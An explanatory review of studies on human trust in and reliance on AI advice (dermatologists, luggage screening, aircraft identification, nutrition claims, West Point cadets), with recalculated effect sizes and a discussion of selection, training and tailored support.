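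| Outcome | Indirect effect per point of propensity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.024 | 0.008 to 0.042 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.025 | 0.009 to 0.044 |
| Relative self-reliance | -0.030 | -0.056 to -0.007 |

Dermatologists who trusted technology more followed both good and bad advice more often, by 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points respectively, as one would expect of people who follow more advice of any kind.

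Küper and colleagues did not calculate the effect on accuracy, but their case counts allow a rough estimate. If every dermatologist had scored one point higher, they would have corrected about 0.025 × 1,384, or 35, more wrong answers and given up about 0.030 × 569, or 17, more right ones. The net gain would be 17 or 18 right answers in 5,352 decisions about lesions, or about 0.3 percentage points.

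Even the direction of this effect is uncertain. A one-point increase in propensity to trust lowers the number of right answers by 19 at the least favourable ends of both intervals, and raises it by 57 at the most favourable ends. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

The small gain comes from the AI's accuracy. The dermatologists had more than twice as many chances to benefit from good advice as to suffer from bad advice. If the AI had been right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as they were, the extra corrections and extra mistakes would have cancelled out. With a worse AI, the more trusting dermatologists would have been less accurate than the others.

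### How far to believe these numbers

The indirect effect leaves out any influence of propensity that doesn't pass through trust in the AI. Each dermatologist gave a single overall rating of that trust, which can't show whether they trusted the AI more on some lesions than on others. If trusting people are better at spotting bad recommendations, the indirect effect could therefore miss much of that skill. Küper and colleagues found no significant effect of propensity on the weight of advice beyond its effect through trust, but this measure doesn't separate good advice from bad.

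The dermatologists rated their trust after the task, so following the AI may have increased their trust as well as resulted from it. Each person had only about six chances to accept a correction and two or three to resist bad advice, which makes individual scores very noisy.

Küper and colleagues planned to analyse all the traits together in one statistical model, but it fitted the data poorly, with an error measure (the RMSEA) of 0.15 when they required less than 0.08. They instead analysed each trait separately, which can make one trait's effect look like another's. For example, dermatologists with less experience trusted the AI more, and if they also had a higher propensity to trust technology, some of the apparent effect of propensity might be due to inexperience.

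Some of the published statistics are also wrong. The paper reports a Cohen's d of 4.5 for the rise in accuracy, which would be an enormous effect. Cohen's d is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and the reported test result (t = 3.3 for 223 people) implies a d of about 0.22. The 4.5 is probably the standard deviation of the change, which was 4.5 percentage points.

They also write that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in relative AI reliance, but the test result (t = 3.7) implies about 6%. That result corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, so they seem to have reported the correlation as a percentage without squaring it. If they made the same mistake with relative self-reliance, the 21% they give should be about 4%. The printed figures would then overstate the variance explained by trust by a factor of four or five.

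### Adjusting to a machine that gets better or worse

The dermatologists had little chance to show the skill that Lee and See had in mind, because the AI's accuracy didn't change, nobody learned which recommendations were right until the end, and the researchers randomized how confident the AI appeared. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) offers a model in which people can judge a system accurately only if relevant cues are available and they notice and use them. The dermatologists had almost no such cues except the lesion itself. Propensity to trust is a separate part of the model.

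Pop (2013) tested Lee and See's suggestion more directly in *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*. The 176 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than others did, both when the aid became more reliable and when it became less so.

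Pop traced the difference to how people explained the aid's errors. Those with high expectations tended to blame the situation, while others blamed the automation. If the aid misses a knife in a crowded suitcase, for example, someone who blames the crowding learns to be careful with crowded suitcases and can still trust the aid with simple ones. Someone who decides the aid is no good doesn't learn when to use it.

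*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports the same pattern among 225 people. When the researchers changed how participants explained the errors, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. The article and Pop's thesis describe the same task and probably share participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

This is the best evidence for Lee and See's view, but the researchers compared people's ratings of their trust in the aid and its perceived reliability, which don't show whether people with high expectations found more weapons. Ratings predict behaviour only loosely, so someone might notice that an aid has got worse and still follow it as often as before.

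Pop's result and the dermatologists' are compatible. People who trust technology may be quicker to notice that a machine has become unreliable, but no better at spotting the one recommendation in five that is bad when a machine's reliability is steady.

### Studies that mostly measured following

Before the study of dermatologists, Küper and Krämer ran a similar experiment in which 250 people sorted paintings into art periods. In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, they found that people with a higher propensity to trust technology trusted the AI more, and that trust affected reliance. This doesn't show that more trusting people were better at choosing which advice to follow.

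The two experiments also suggest that expertise matters. The dermatologists trusted their AI less than the general public trusted the AI for paintings. Their caution led them to correct fewer of their wrong answers after good advice but keep more of their right answers after bad advice, whereas a high propensity to trust has the opposite effect.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisors as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and randomised whether each recommendation was correct.

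People with little knowledge or experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take the peak in the middle group as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But many of the recommendations were right, so switching was often correct, and the rates alone don't show which group relied on the AI too much.

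In a further analysis of people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to switch, although Horowitz and Kahn did not report a similar result for trust in AI.

Their results on trust are less clear. People with above-average trust in AI responded more to being told that an AI had been extensively tested, which fits Lee and See's idea that trusting people pay attention to what a machine can do. This stronger response couldn't make them more accurate, because the "tested" AI was right no more often than the other. Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people with more positive attitudes to AI relied on it more. Yet in their regressions, which control for AI background and other factors,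 more positive attitudes went with slightly less switching.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied people's decision-making habits rather than their trust. They asked 810 volunteers whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for six statements and wrong for four.

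Psychologists call the tendency to leave decisions to others buckpassing. Participants with a strong tendency to do this looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with a weak tendency. They also said they relied on it more and spent less time on its explanations. People who believed conversational AI is usually right were also more likely to look at the verdict.

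Looking at the AI's verdict doesn't seem to have helped. When the verdict was right, people who looked judged 90% of statements correctly, compared with 84% for those who didn't. When it was wrong, the figures were 23% and 57%. As six of the ten verdicts were right, this works out at about 63% overall for people who looked and 73% for those who didn't. Part of the gap may be because people looked when they found a statement hard.

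If looking at the AI's verdict did lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, doing it for an extra 8% of statements would lower overall accuracy by less than one point. The strongest buckpassers scored 68% and the weakest 71%, but accuracy did not differ significantly between decision-making styles. The study measured who sought the AI's advice, but Mei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether buckpassers relied on it too much, because participants didn't have to give an answer before seeing the verdict.

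### Cadets who were harder to mislead

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and accuracy during practice.

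The cadets' trust in AI averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's averaged 0.59. After the researchers controlled for the other factors, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice (coefficient 0.071, standard error 0.116), so a trust questionnaire would have been little help in finding the people who were hard to mislead.

Discernment requires accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice, since someone who ignores all advice will also resist the bad. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These percentages are hard to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. Anyone who kept their answer in those rounds would count as having rejected good advice. The public's percentage was calculated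 from 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted, given five easier rounds per person and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

The cadets responded more than the public to information about the advisor's quality. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the advisor had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

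### Choosing people by their trust scores

The dermatologists' results suggest that an employer whose staff ignore an accurate machine would gain little accuracy by hiring people who trust technology. A propensity questionnaire takes a couple of minutes, and high scorers would probably use the machine slightly more. But even the full four points between the lowest and highest possible scores would have raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points. If the employer later bought a less accurate machine, the same people could make worse judgements by relying on it more.

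No one has established what score would be high enough. In a review of questionnaires and tests of AI competence, Verí found no basis for workplace cutoffs and warned that a trust score does not measure competence. People's ratings of their own AI skills are not a good measure of it either, since across three studies they correlated at only about 0.06 with scores on tests of AI knowledge. Applicants could also easily work out which answers an employer wants.

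A cutoff might favour some nationalities too. Lee and See cite a survey in which 501 Americans trusted other people in general more than 1,136 Japanese respondents did. If trust in machines varies between countries in a similar way, employers would be choosing partly by culture.

Employers could instead give applicants a sample of the work, with a machine that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow good and bad advice. This measures the skill directly but takes time. To estimate one person's relative self-reliance to within about 10 percentage points, an employer would need around 50 cases in which the applicant is right at first and the machine is wrong. The 24 lesions gave each dermatologist only two or three such cases. Employers could collect these cases faster by making the machine wrong more often, but applicants might notice and become warier than they would be at work.

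### Training

Training seems more promising than selection because discernment probably depends on things people can learn. In Pop's research, people who adjusted their trust well explained errors in a particular way, and the later article showed that researchers could change such explanations. A trainer could ask trainees what a machine's past mistakes had in common, so that they learn when the machine is likely to be wrong.

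The cadets receive instruction in working with AI, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their results suggest training could reduce automation bias. But the cadets had also passed a demanding selection process, were more likely than the public to have studied science or engineering, and took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common. Researchers can't tell how much of the difference was due to training without randomly assigning some people to receive it. Horowitz also described the cadets' training as "probably not representative of the average military right now".

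*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise recommends training, along with better design and procedures, after studying accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence systems. Such case studies can show what went wrong but don't measure how much training would have helped.

A little training might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate AI background switched most often. If their background caused this, a short introductory course could lead beginners to follow more advice before they had learned to question it. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens as someone learns more.

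### Giving different people different help

Küper and colleagues propose using these traits to decide what support people need. Less experienced users with a high propensity to trust technology would get help spotting the AI's errors, while experienced doctors would be encouraged to reconsider their first answers.

The second half of this advice addresses the larger problem, since the dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite good advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer after bad advice only 82 times. Warnings about the AI's errors could easily do more harm than good if they made people reject good advice as well. Experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less, but they were not significantly more accurate on their own, so they had as much reason as the others to consider its advice.

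Mei and colleagues suggest letting people choose how long and detailed an AI's explanations are, because people who like to leave decisions to others spend less time reading the explanations. This would adapt the help to each person without a questionnaire. Mei and colleagues have not tested whether it improves decisions.

A hospital could also record each doctor's first answers, the AI's advice and the eventual diagnoses. After enough cases, the hospital could tell a doctor how often the AI had been right when the two disagreed, and on what kinds of lesion. Doctors who trust technology too much and those who trust it too little could both learn from this without filling in a propensity scale.
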